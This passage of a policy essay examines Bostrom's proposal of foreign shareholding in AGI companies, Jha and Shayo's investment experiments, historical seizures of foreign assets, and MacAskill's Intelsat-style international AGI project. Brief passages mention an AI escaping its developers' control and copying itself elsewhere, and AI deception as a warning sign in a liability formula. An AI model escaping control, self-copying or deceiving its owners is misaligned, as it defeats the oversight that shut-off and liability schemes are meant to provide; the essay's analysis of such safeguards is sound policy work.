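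It also matters who buys the shares. The leader can only go as slowly as its most threatening competitor allows, so selling shares to Norway or Saudi Arabia would not slow the race if China was in second place, nor would selling them to China if an American company was second. In an earlier example, the leading American firm was 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.4, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese firm with an enmity of 0.8. The domestic rival held the leader's safety level to 0.25. If China took a 20% stake in the leader, the highest safety level at which the leader could still deter the Chinese firm would rise from 0.38 to 0.5, but the leader would stay at 0.25 because its American rival would be just as eager to win.

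OGI-1 has an advantage here. If the two American firms merged, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.5. Even if the merger increased China's enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader could still maintain about 0.38, compared with 0.30 if China had no stake.

Government help for AGI Corp could cancel this benefit. Suppose the lead is 1/3, China's enmity is 0.8 and its stake is 20%, so the safety level is 0.56. Chip restrictions then lengthen the lead to 0.4 but raise China's enmity to 1. The safety level falls to 0.5 despite the longer lead.

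The leader could also own a stake in the runner-up's project. If that stake were 20%, the runner-up would keep only 80% of the payoff from winning, so it would have less to gain by overtaking. With a lead of 1/3 and an enmity of 1, this would raise the safety level slightly further, from 0.42 to 0.44. Bostrom says that any technically capable country could host an AGI company under his model, though his example includes only an American one.

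### Do stakes change people's minds?

The model treats enmity as fixed and subtracts the dividends from it. Owning shares might also reduce enmity itself by changing how people feel about a conflict. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested this idea on 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters, starting about six weeks before the March 2015 election.

They chose 1,036 of the voters at random and gave them either assets that tracked the price of Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy such assets. Each person's holding was worth $50 or $100 at the start. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants received an update and could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings. If they made no decision, they lost the tenth they could have traded, so they had a reason to pay attention. The other 309 voters received nothing and served as a control group.

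The researchers sent no political messages and asked about politics in separate surveys, so that participants would not guess the study's purpose and say what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This seems to have worked. When the researchers asked what the study might teach them, one participant mentioned the election and seven mentioned politics in some other way.

In Israel, left and right divide mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. Left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks, won 24.8% of the vote in the control group and 30.9% among those offered assets. Right-wing parties, which were sceptical of talks, won 35.8% in the control group and 31.2% among those offered assets. After adjusting for other differences between voters, Jha and Shayo found that a gain as large as the left's would occur by chance about once in 90 experiments if the assets had no effect.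 A loss as large as the right's would occur about once in 15, so the evidence for it is weaker.

A year later, the researchers reached 943 of the original participants, and those who had been offered assets were still about five percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

People did not seem to be voting to protect their investments. The researchers made a third of the investors give up their assets just before the election, and the effect on them was at least as strong as on those who kept theirs. Holdings of $50 had almost as much effect as holdings of $100. Investors read more financial news, expected peace to do more for Israel's economy, and became more willing to accept specific concessions, such as dividing Jerusalem. Cautious people changed their minds the most, which suggests they had begun to see the existing situation as risky.

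This is encouraging for Bostrom, because it suggests that even small holdings can affect opinions about a long and bitter conflict. But it offers little support for the idea that rivals need to own shares in each other's companies, since Israeli shares affected opinions about as much as Palestinian ones. People offered Palestinian shares were much more likely to say that the shares' value depended on peaceful relations, but they were less likely to accept them and paid less attention to them. Israeli shares also performed better during the experiment, which makes the two hard to compare. If shares change opinions by teaching investors what conflict would cost them, Chinese investors could perhaps learn this from shares listed in Shanghai.

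It is also unclear whether owning shares in AGI Corp would have the same effect. Progress towards peace tends to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, and Jha and Shayo chose banks, telephone companies and broad indices for their experiment. They would expect a weaker effect from large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. AGI Corp could be one of those companies if it sold AI to the Pentagon. Its shares might rise if the US government announced a crash programme to beat China, and foreign shareholders would then profit from the race they were supposed to discourage.

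The participants were ordinary voters in a democracy, whereas a few senior officials would decide whether China raced. The assets also had no apparent effect on votes in the West Bank or the Jerusalem region, although religious participants across the sample became more open to concessions. People with the strongest commitments might therefore be the slowest to change their behaviour.

*Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* (2025) reports another result from Israelis who held or traded shares for up to seven weeks. Investing made them about six percentage points more likely to say they trusted other people in general, an increase of about a quarter over the control group. More trust would help two countries that would each hold back if they expected the other to do so. However, this result comes from the same 2015 experiment as the first, so it is not independent confirmation.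 People can also trust strangers without trusting a foreign government's promises about AGI.

### Investment did not prevent war in 1914

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, found that countries with closer financial ties had fewer military disputes. They argued that these ties let governments show they are serious without fighting, and doubted that governments simply held back for fear of losing money. A threat that sends the stock market down visibly harms the leader's own economy, so the other side is more likely to believe it and negotiate. This could help in an AI crisis if there were time to negotiate.

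*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded heavily with each other, but more likely to fight if each traded heavily with the rest of the world. A country with many trading partners can more easily do without one of them. By the same reasoning, shares in AGI Corp would restrain a rival more if the rival could not get a similar return elsewhere. It might have no such alternative if AGI Corp was certain to win, but a rival with a promising project of its own would have one.

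These are comparisons between countries, not experiments, and investors prefer places where they expect peace. Some of the apparent effect of investment on war could therefore be an effect of expected war on investment. Jha and Shayo also mention historical research suggesting that new financial assets eased social conflict in England, the United States and Japan. But those investors lived in the same country as their opponents, so the cases are only loosely comparable to a race between the United States and China.

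The best-known counterexample is the First World War. In 1914 Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners, and London insurers covered much of Germany's merchant fleet. A few years earlier, Norman Angell's popular book *The Great Illusion* had argued that the financial links between modern countries would make war ruinous even for the winner. Leading bankers in London urged the government to stay out. Angell was largely right about the cost, but governments fought anyway because they feared for their security and alliances.

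Financial ties may still help restrain governments, even though they did not prevent the First World War. In 1911, during a dispute between France and Germany over Morocco, investors withdrew money from Berlin and set off a financial panic, and some historians think this helped persuade Germany to settle. In 1914, bond prices hardly moved until the last week of July, so most investors apparently saw the danger too late to do much about it. Investors could have even less warning of a crisis over AGI, especially if the most important work was secret.

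Investment can also make a third country more afraid. By 1914 about a quarter of French foreign investment was in Russia, France's ally. Some of it paid for railways that would let the Russian army mobilise faster, and German generals who foresaw this preferred to fight sooner. OGI could have a similar effect if America's allies put their savings into AGI Corp while China stayed out. The company would have more money and a longer lead, and China, the country most likely to attack it, would have no stake in it to lose.

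### Who would get rich

Some people object to OGI even if it would weaken the race. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, did so in a comment on Bostrom's paper. Dai had declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid signalling that starting another AI company was a good idea. By August 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Dai believes that founders and early investors in AGI companies have made a catastrophe more likely, and that OGI would legitimise the fortunes they stand to make. The objection concerns incentives as well as fairness, since large rewards for risking other people's lives will encourage more people to do so.

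Bostrom replied that the economy does not generally pay people according to how they affect the risk of extinction. He thinks there should be a presumption against retroactively taking money from people who followed the rules at the time, and that praise and blame may be better ways to respond to their conduct. He says governments could still tax very large gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. A tax close to 100% would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with open global investment (OGI), because it would scare away the investors the model depends on.

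His reply deals with fairness better than with incentives. A slightly higher tax on wealth above a trillion dollars is unlikely to deter someone from starting a reckless AI company. But nationalisation would not necessarily remove the incentive either. If the American government bought the companies at a fair price, as the Constitution requires, it would pay the same founders and early investors before anyone knew whether AGI was safe. Only seizure without compensation would deny them the reward, and that would probably also end foreign investment.

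Another commenter suggested making AI companies pay for the risks they create, and cited a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. If an AI system caused harm, its owners would owe damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a number greater than 1, and N counts how many of eight warning signs were present, such as deception by the AI or careless monitoring by its owner. If F is 2 and three of the warning signs contributed, the company owes eight times as much as it would have with none. Shareholders would then lose a lot of money from a near miss and have a reason to demand precautions. The threat would work less well for the worst disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay and there might be nobody left to sue it.

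This limit on what shareholders can lose could also make their desire for profit dangerous. Suppose AGI Corp is worth $3 trillion and considers releasing a model that has a 90% chance of doubling the company's value and a 10% chance of bankrupting it and causing $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. On average, shareholders would gain $2.4 trillion and everyone else would lose $10 trillion. A board that cared only about the share price would release the model.

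Bostrom expects AGI Corp to pursue more than a higher share price. Its shareholders would have to live in the world its products created, so they might support precautions that reduced their dividends. The company could also register as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more freedom to pursue aims other than profit, and charities could buy some of the shares. These measures would probably help most in OGI-1. Bostrom acknowledges that in OGI-N, a company that refused to sell a harmful product might leave the profit to a competitor.

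Listing the company on a stock exchange could also improve safety. Bostrom counts disclosure requirements, closer scrutiny and whistleblower protections among the reasons AI companies have avoided selling shares to the public. These can help outsiders judge whether a model is safe, and a secret national project would offer few of them. But disclosure could also show competitors how close they are, which makes everyone less careful in some of the race models.

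The main remaining safeguard is the host government's power to impose safety rules, and widespread shareholding could weaken support for using it. *How financial markets shape social values and political views* (Margalit and Shayo, VoxEU) describes an experiment with 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. People who received money to invest became less sympathetic to regulating the market and taxing investment gains, according to UnHerd (2019). The change was larger among people on the left and seemed largely unrelated to how well their investments performed. The experiment did not cover AI safety, and people may dislike financial regulation while wanting strict rules for dangerous technology. But AGI Corp's shareholders would have a much more direct reason to oppose a delay.

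Foreign governments that owned shares would also have a financial reason to want faster releases. If China owned a fifth of AGI Corp, it would lose money each time Washington delayed a model for more tests, and it might press for an earlier release even though its own people would also be in danger. Bostrom's share classes could reduce this pressure by reserving most of the votes for countries that had agreed to a safety framework. But a rival that refused to sign would then own shares that gained value when AGI Corp hurried, and have hardly any votes to slow the company down.

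## Could rival powers invest, and could they rely on what they bought?

Foreign shareholding can slow the race between countries only if the country in second place holds shares and expects them to pay out. Gulf states have invested heavily in American AI companies. China, whose stake would matter most, has been shut out of the biggest recent share sales, and even if it could buy shares, it would have reasons to doubt that they would pay out.

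### Who has bought in so far

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest in buying stakes. Its technology investment firm, MGX, owns parts of three competing developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) lists four funding rounds that MGX joined between January and May 2026, which together raised $237 billion from all investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined the last of these rounds, adding to its earlier stake in Anthropic, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

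Anyone with a suitable broker can also buy shares in Google's parent company, Meta and, since June 2026, SpaceX. On 19 November, Anthropic became the first listed company whose main business is frontier AI. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each and raised another $26 billion privately from technology companies such as Nvidia, Google and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. OpenAI was still private but preparing for a possible listing.

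These state holdings are large in dollars but small as a share of the companies. MGX told Bloomberg that it had gained about $20 billion on Anthropic by the end of the first day's trading (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The company was then worth roughly $1.8 trillion, so the gain was about 1% of its value. MGX's stake is worth more than the gain, since it also includes what MGX paid. But a 20% holding, the upper limit in Bostrom's example, would have cost about $350 billion, far more than the $49 billion in MGX's entire AI fund.

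Foreign owners also get very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. A government that bought a fifth of the ordinary voting shares would therefore have about 10% of the votes on those matters and no vote on most directors. This structure is close to Bostrom's suggestion of separating money from control, although Anthropic designed it to protect its mission rather than to make foreign ownership safe.

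Even investors from friendly countries struggled to buy shares in the initial sale. About 1,200 institutions placed orders and more than half got nothing, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026). The shares went overwhelmingly to Americans, and most European investors received none. That is normal for a popular American listing, but a system meant to spread ownership around the world would need to reserve shares for foreigners.

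### What keeps China out

Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic excluded institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong from its IPO. Several banks turned away their orders, citing the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control trade in defence products. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) also reports that SpaceX had done the same in June. Arms rules are more clearly relevant to a company that builds rockets than to one that sells a chatbot and coding tools. The banks may have preferred losing some customers to arguing with Washington.

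The exclusion covered the initial sale. It is much harder to keep particular buyers away from shares that trade on Nasdaq every day. Bostrom also notes that investors from unfriendly countries can get diluted exposure through listed firms, such as SoftBank, that own part of an AI company. These routes suit a fund that wants a modest profit, but a government that wanted a fifth of AGI Corp would need American permission.

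A rival power would have to get permission to invest from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases on security grounds. Since 2018 its powers have covered some small stakes as well as takeovers. If a company makes sensitive technology or holds sensitive data on more than a million people, the committee can review any foreign investment that brings a board seat, unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. The president can block a purchase or order the owner to sell. In 2019 the committee made the Chinese company Kunlun agree to sell the dating app Grindr, which it had controlled for three years. Kunlun sold at a profit, so a forced sale does not always cost the owner money.

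In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump told officials to use these powers to restrict Chinese investment in American technology. The memorandum also welcomed passive investment from every country, meaning stakes without votes, influence over management or access to secrets. In principle, China could therefore buy shares without votes. Bostrom would offer it slightly more, since even his most basic shares carry one vote each. The treatment of Chinese orders in November suggests that in practice China would have trouble buying even non-voting shares.

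The United States also limits American investment in Chinese AI. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from many private investments in Chinese AI companies, including those that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025. The Treasury exempted publicly traded shares, so an American fund could buy shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax after it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Owning a large part of each other's leading projects would give both countries something to lose, but the rules make this harder.

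China also restricts investment in both directions. Its citizens may change only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and may not use that money to buy foreign shares directly. Institutions can buy foreign shares only within a national quota, which stood at about $170 billion in mid-2025, less than half the price of a fifth of Anthropic. Beijing could still pay for a large stake from its foreign reserves, which exceed $3 trillion. China reviews foreign investment in important information technology on security grounds. Foreigners who invest in many of its internet companies own shares in an offshore company, which has contracts entitling it to the Chinese company's profits. If Beijing stopped recognising those contracts, foreign shareholders would have little to claim.

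These restrictions could easily grow. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that Washington might limit AI companies' dealings with Chinese entities and that Beijing might retaliate by restricting American models.

### What the United States is afraid of

American officials have two main worries about foreign owners, and passive shares deal with only the first, which is that investors will learn secrets. A director appointed by a foreign government might hear how a new model was trained or when the company expects to finish it. A passive investor, who receives only dividends and published accounts, learns nothing that isn't public. But that investor also can't tell whether AGI Corp is keeping its safety promises or secretly working for the Pentagon, so the shares that are safest for the United States to sell are the least reassuring for China to own.

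The other worry is that investors could gain leverage, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every few months will hesitate to offend the people who may provide it. In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which WIRED obtained, Amodei acknowledged that the prospect of Gulf money in future rounds could give the investors some soft power and make it harder to refuse other things they wanted, such as large data centres. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts the company's warnings about repressive governments with Abu Dhabi's part-ownership of it. A public listing reduces this dependence, because a company that can sell shares to millions of people needs any one government's money less.

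Investors can also have ties to rival powers. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42, a founding partner of MGX, used equipment from China's Huawei until American officials objected. G42 agreed to remove the equipment around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. American money gave the US government the same kind of influence over a foreign company that it fears others will gain.

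### Why the promise might not last

Suppose the United States overcame these worries and let China buy a fifth of AGI Corp. The shares would reassure China only if it expected the United States to honour them after AGI arrived, when the temptation to renege would be greatest.

Mining companies face a milder form of this problem, which economists call the obsolescing bargain. A government offers generous terms to attract a foreign company. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move the mine elsewhere, so the government can demand a larger share. AGI Corp's foreign shareholders would be in a similar position, because by the time the company succeeded it would already have spent their money on chips and training.

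The main penalty for a government that cheats investors is that lenders usually become wary and charge it more. The United States has a lot to lose from this, because foreigners hold around $9 trillion of its government debt. But a government that expected AGI to multiply the size of its economy might not care what foreign lenders thought, and it would have more to gain by breaking its promise to investors.

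Suppose a 20% stake has an 80% chance of being worth $600 billion, because AI turns out to be very profitable but not revolutionary, and a 20% chance of being worth $30 trillion, because AGI transforms the economy. Suppose also that Washington would honour the shares 95% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second. It would then honour them 78% of the time overall, but the stake would be worth about $1.1 trillion on average, or 16% of the $6.5 trillion it would be worth if the shares were always honoured.

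In the race model, with a lead of 1/3 and an enmity of 1, a fully trusted stake of this size raised the leader's safety level from 0.33 to 0.42. A stake discounted to 16% of its value would raise it only to about 0.34, too small a gain to justify the effort. The probabilities are invented, but they show why a government's good record of respecting foreign property in normal times is weak evidence that it would respect foreign stakes in AGI.

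Losing the shares is also only one of the things that could go wrong for China:

- **Seizure.** Washington could take the shares, freeze the dividends or tax them away.
- **An export ban.** China could keep its shares and dividends, but AGI Corp could not sell it the AI. The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 showed how quickly export controls can do this.
- **Exclusion from the technology.** China could rent the AI but be refused the chips, model weights and research it would need to build its own. It would then depend on a supplier that could cut it off at any time.

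Shares can compensate for the last two at best, and money is poor compensation for a country that fears for its security. This is the main reason Bostrom doesn't expect shares alone to end China's own project.

Allies have similar fears. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, argues that countries will find it increasingly intolerable to rely on others for any essential AI input. He describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access to American chips, capped what most of the world could buy, and in effect banned sales to about 25 adversaries. The Trump administration scrapped the rule within months. Countries under the cap were presumably relieved, but they had also seen that a change of president could alter their access to chips.

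### Three owners who lost control

The closest historical parallel is Iran's purchase of a stake in a foreign uranium enrichment plant, which it made to secure a supply of a dangerous technology's main product. France and several partners set up a company called Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium for power stations, and Iran took over Sweden's 10% share when Sweden withdrew. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards the plant, in southern France, and was to receive a tenth of the enriched uranium.

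After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of its nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for its loan back. French companies claimed compensation for the broken contracts, and French courts froze the money. The dispute lasted until 1991, when France agreed to repay the rest of the loan with interest, about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its indirect shareholding. By then it had revived its nuclear programme and wanted the uranium, but France refused to deliver any, arguing that the supply contract had lapsed.

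Iran kept its shares and recovered its money, but never got the fuel. It didn't get the enrichment technology either, which France had withheld from its partners from the beginning. Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that they cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium at home. The argument is convenient for a government that may also have wanted the ability to build a bomb, and Iran was the first to break the agreement. Even so, the stake gave Iran a grievance it could use to justify its own programme, which is the opposite of what Bostrom hopes for.

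Seizure is rarer between countries at peace, but war makes it easy. By 1917, German companies owned much of the American chemical industry and thousands of patents. When the United States entered the First World War, Congress created an Alien Property Custodian to hold enemy property in trust, and owners could hope to get it back after the war. In March 1918, Congress gave the custodian wide powers to sell it.

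In December 1918, a month after the fighting stopped, the custodian auctioned the American business of the drug maker Bayer for $5.3 million. A foundation set up to help American industry bought about 4,500 German-owned patents for roughly $250,000 and licensed them to American firms. In 1928 Congress agreed to return most of the remaining property and sale proceeds, but by then the German companies had lost their position in the American market. The patents were worth far more to the United States than their price, because they let American companies make things they had previously bought from Germany. A government would be tempted to seize a rival's shares in AGI Corp mainly for the money, since it would already have the technology.

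The case of Nexperia shows that a government can also take control of a company without taking ownership of it. Nexperia, which belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars in the Netherlands and elsewhere. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law that let a minister block the company's decisions, because it feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and gave an administrator almost all the voting power in Wingtech's shares.

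China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which finished about 70% of its chips. Carmakers as far away as Mexico ran short of chips, and in November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could not run it. This happened in peacetime, in a country with a strong reputation for respecting property rights. If a government will intervene like this over chips that cost a few cents each, a Chinese official would be naive to expect more restraint over AGI.

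### Bostrom's safeguards

Bostrom suggests several ways to reassure investors, most of which protect their shares better than their access to the AI. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Safeguard | Seizure of shares | Export ban on the AI | Exclusion from the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | Makes it more embarrassing | Little effect | Little effect |
| Treaties | May entitle owners to compensation | Only if the treaty covers exports | Only if the treaty covers technology |
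| Data centres abroad | Keeps some assets out of reach | May keep the AI running locally | May let a country seize the model |
| Shut-off keys | Makes it less profitable | Lets other countries retaliate | Lets other countries retaliate |

**Pledges.** American leaders could promise, when AGI Corp is founded and regularly afterwards, not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Such promises are easy to make, and could deter a president from seizing the company for a small political gain. They would be a weaker deterrent once AGI was close. Congress wrote the custodian's duty as a trustee into law, and that duty lasted about five months. A pledge could also be dangerous if people believed it. If China slowed its own project because it trusted an American promise, and a later president broke that promise, China might conclude that it had been tricked and had very little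 time left to respond.

A treaty is harder to abandon than a promise made in a speech, and it can let investors take a government to an international tribunal. The United States and China have no investment treaty, and talks about one stalled almost a decade ago. If they did sign one, it would probably let each side do whatever it considers necessary for its essential security, as American investment treaties normally do, and the United States would give security as its reason for cutting China off. Old treaties between the United States and Prussia promised that merchants could leave with their property if war broke out. When Germany asked the United States to confirm this in February 1917, the United States refused and replied that German attacks on shipping had already violated the treaties.

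A stronger treaty could also make safety rules expensive. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early. Vattenfall, Sweden's state-owned energy company, took Germany to arbitration under an investment treaty, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion. If the United States halted AGI Corp's most advanced model for a year, foreign shareholders might also demand compensation. Officials would then have another reason to let a model go ahead when they doubted its safety. A treaty could avoid this by exempting genuine safety measures, but Washington could describe almost any restriction as a safety measure, so the exemption would weaken investors' protection.

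**Data centres abroad.** AGI Corp could keep some of its chips, research and model weights in other countries. If Washington knew it could not capture everything, it would have less reason to try. Nexperia's Chinese factories gave Beijing this kind of bargaining power, and it worked quickly. It would probably work less well for AI because models, unlike factories, can be copied. If AGI Corp kept copies in America, a foreign government that seized a data centre would deprive the United States of computing power but not of the model.

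However, the seizure would give the foreign government a working copy of the model, possibly one that the United States had judged too dangerous to release. Every extra site would give hackers and spies another target. And a regulator who wanted to pause all work on a model would have to persuade each country where it was running. Washington might accept these risks in Abu Dhabi, where American companies are already planning very large data centres. It would not accept them in China, so the protection would go mostly to countries that needed it least.

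Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion is to build remote switches into the American data centres. Each of M countries would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages. The data centres would run only while they received messages from at least N countries, so M − N + 1 countries could stop them by withholding their messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, any six could shut AGI Corp down until it respected their rights.

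This is the only one of the four safeguards that could punish an export ban as severely as a seizure. It might also help with safety, because the key-holders could stop an AI that had escaped its developers' control, unless it had already copied itself elsewhere. But the United States would own the buildings and could try to disconnect the switches before it broke its promise. Foreign inspectors would have to check the hardware regularly and know where all of AGI Corp's chips were.

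Choosing N, the number of countries needed to stop the data centres, is even harder. If N is six, China needs five other countries to agree before it can protect itself, and most of them may be American allies. If N is two, China needs only one partner, but so does every other country with a key. If N is one, China can switch off American AI when it invades Taiwan. The American armed forces would not depend on such a system. They would want separate data centres without switches, which China would fear most.

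## Can a national project be opened to rival governments?

A government that doesn't trust shares in an American company might prefer to join the project that builds AGI. Several writers have proposed projects that governments would own and run together, so that each could watch the work, vote on it and use the results. Like a purely national project, a joint project would stop companies in the member countries from racing one another. It would ease the race with China only if China joined, or at least stopped training its own frontier models.

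### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a detailed design for a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Other governments, including China's, could join later.

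The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to pay for successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies and private investors would receive profits but no votes.

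The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. The founders hold 67% between them, so they could pass a major decision against the wishes of every other country only if practically all of them agreed. If companies bought the whole 23%, however, the United States would hold 52 of every 77 shares that could still vote, or 68%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself, and only the six-founder rule would prevent it from making major decisions alone.

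Members would promise not to train any model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The project could make an exception if it could check that the model would not learn to automate much of AI research. This ban would end the race between American companies to build the frontier model and keep the allies from starting rival projects. Companies could still compete to sell smaller models.

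The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to put it far ahead of competitors. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks being able to stop for a few months at the most dangerous stage would be worth it, though that depends on leaders being willing to stop.

Countries outside the project would benefit from not racing. A country would be in good standing if it had not trained a model above the limit without permission or launched cyberattacks on members. It would then receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise from members not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose these benefits and be barred from AI-related trade.

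These conditions are the main difference between MacAskill's plan and Bostrom's open global investment. China could own a fifth of Bostrom's AGI Corp and keep racing, but MacAskill's plan would make it choose between racing and receiving a share. But the reward for compliance looks small. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so its free share would be just under 1% of the project. The draft treaty lists the right to buy advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or better, only as a benefit of membership. Washington already allows some sales of the more powerful H200, so if China complied without joining, it might have worse access to chips than it has now.

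Full membership would not give China a veto either. Even if it bought the entire 23%, it would have less than the one-third of votes needed to block a major decision.

Other terms would restrain the United States. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of each founding country could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of six founders. Without such protections, the allies might keep their own projects in reserve, fearing that Washington would seize the joint project once it had AGI. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse to give other countries the power to shut down the data centres. In a milder version, each founder could destroy only the chips it owned.

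The voting rules would do less for safety than they seem to. A group of worried allies could block a hasty release, because deployment is a major decision. But starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could order one with its own 52% of the votes. The draft treaty also requires a responsible scaling policy, which two thirds of the votes must approve, but it has no provision for what happens if members can't agree on one.

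MacAskill expects many of the plan's details to be wrong, but wrote them down so that governments would have something to work from if political opinion suddenly changed. He worries that the project would be bureaucratic and make poor decisions, and that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. He has grown more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to be enough to make AI do what people intend. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that the organisation doesn't plan to pursue.

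### How the original Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but well ahead in communications satellites, and could have built a worldwide network alone. It chose to share one, largely to win influence in developing countries before the Soviet Union did (Hadshar, 2025, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the country. In August 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries.

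Members invested according to how much they expected to use the system, and voted in the same proportion. The United States made the most international telephone calls, so it began with about 61% of the votes. New members could take no more than 17% between them, which kept the American share above half.

The allies had some power too. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans needed support from members with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

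In practice, most votes were unanimous. Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, recalls an exception from his time at Comsat. NASA offered to pay for a satellite to support its crewed flights. The Swiss delegate objected that it would delay a larger satellite that many more European countries could use, but the American chairman persuaded the committee to approve NASA's satellite.

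American control did not last. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, and Comsat lost the management of the system by 1979. Hadshar argues that the United States had knowingly traded later influence for speed and early control, because it cared most about the first choices, such as which type of satellite to build. Both sides expected the allies to catch up technically, so the allies had some reason to trust a promise to renegotiate. MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, expiring within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But the United States would have less and less reason to give up votes if AGI made it stronger each month.

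The United States also tried to protect Intelsat from competitors, with mixed results. In the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House official advised refusing to launch any communications satellite that didn't fit Intelsat's objectives. Other countries could design satellites, but outside the Soviet bloc only the Americans could readily put them into the right orbit. France and West Germany were then building a satellite called Symphonie. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* traces Europe's decision to build its own rocket to the conditions Washington set for launching Symphonie. ArianeGroup makes the rocket and may favour this account, but historians generally agree that American launch policy influenced the decision. Ariane later won most of the world's commercial launches. A national AI project that withheld chips from outsiders could likewise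 lead them to make their own.

### Why the Soviet Union stayed out

The United States invited the Soviet Union to join Intelsat in 1964. According to *Intersputnik* (1972), a CIA memorandum that was secret at the time, the Soviets would have received 0.5% of the votes. They objected to this share and to Intelsat's aim of running a single worldwide system, which they saw as hostile to their own satellites. They also complained that the membership rules excluded East Germany, North Korea and the People's Republic of China.

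In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat in which each country would have one vote. This equality was mostly symbolic, since only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. Nine communist countries signed the agreement in November 1971. By May 1972, Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites, while Intersputnik's prototype was still in testing.

Low voting power was probably not the Soviet Union's only reason for staying out. Hadshar notes that most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so the country had little use for an international network. Even so, 0.5% of the votes was a poor offer to a superpower, and MacAskill would offer China little more unless it bought a stake.

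Both rivals eventually joined, the People's Republic of China in August 1977 and the Soviet Union in July 1991, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry for the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*. Taiwan's government had withdrawn in December 1976, United Nations treaty records show. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off his list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely, despite Taiwan's importance to the chip supply.

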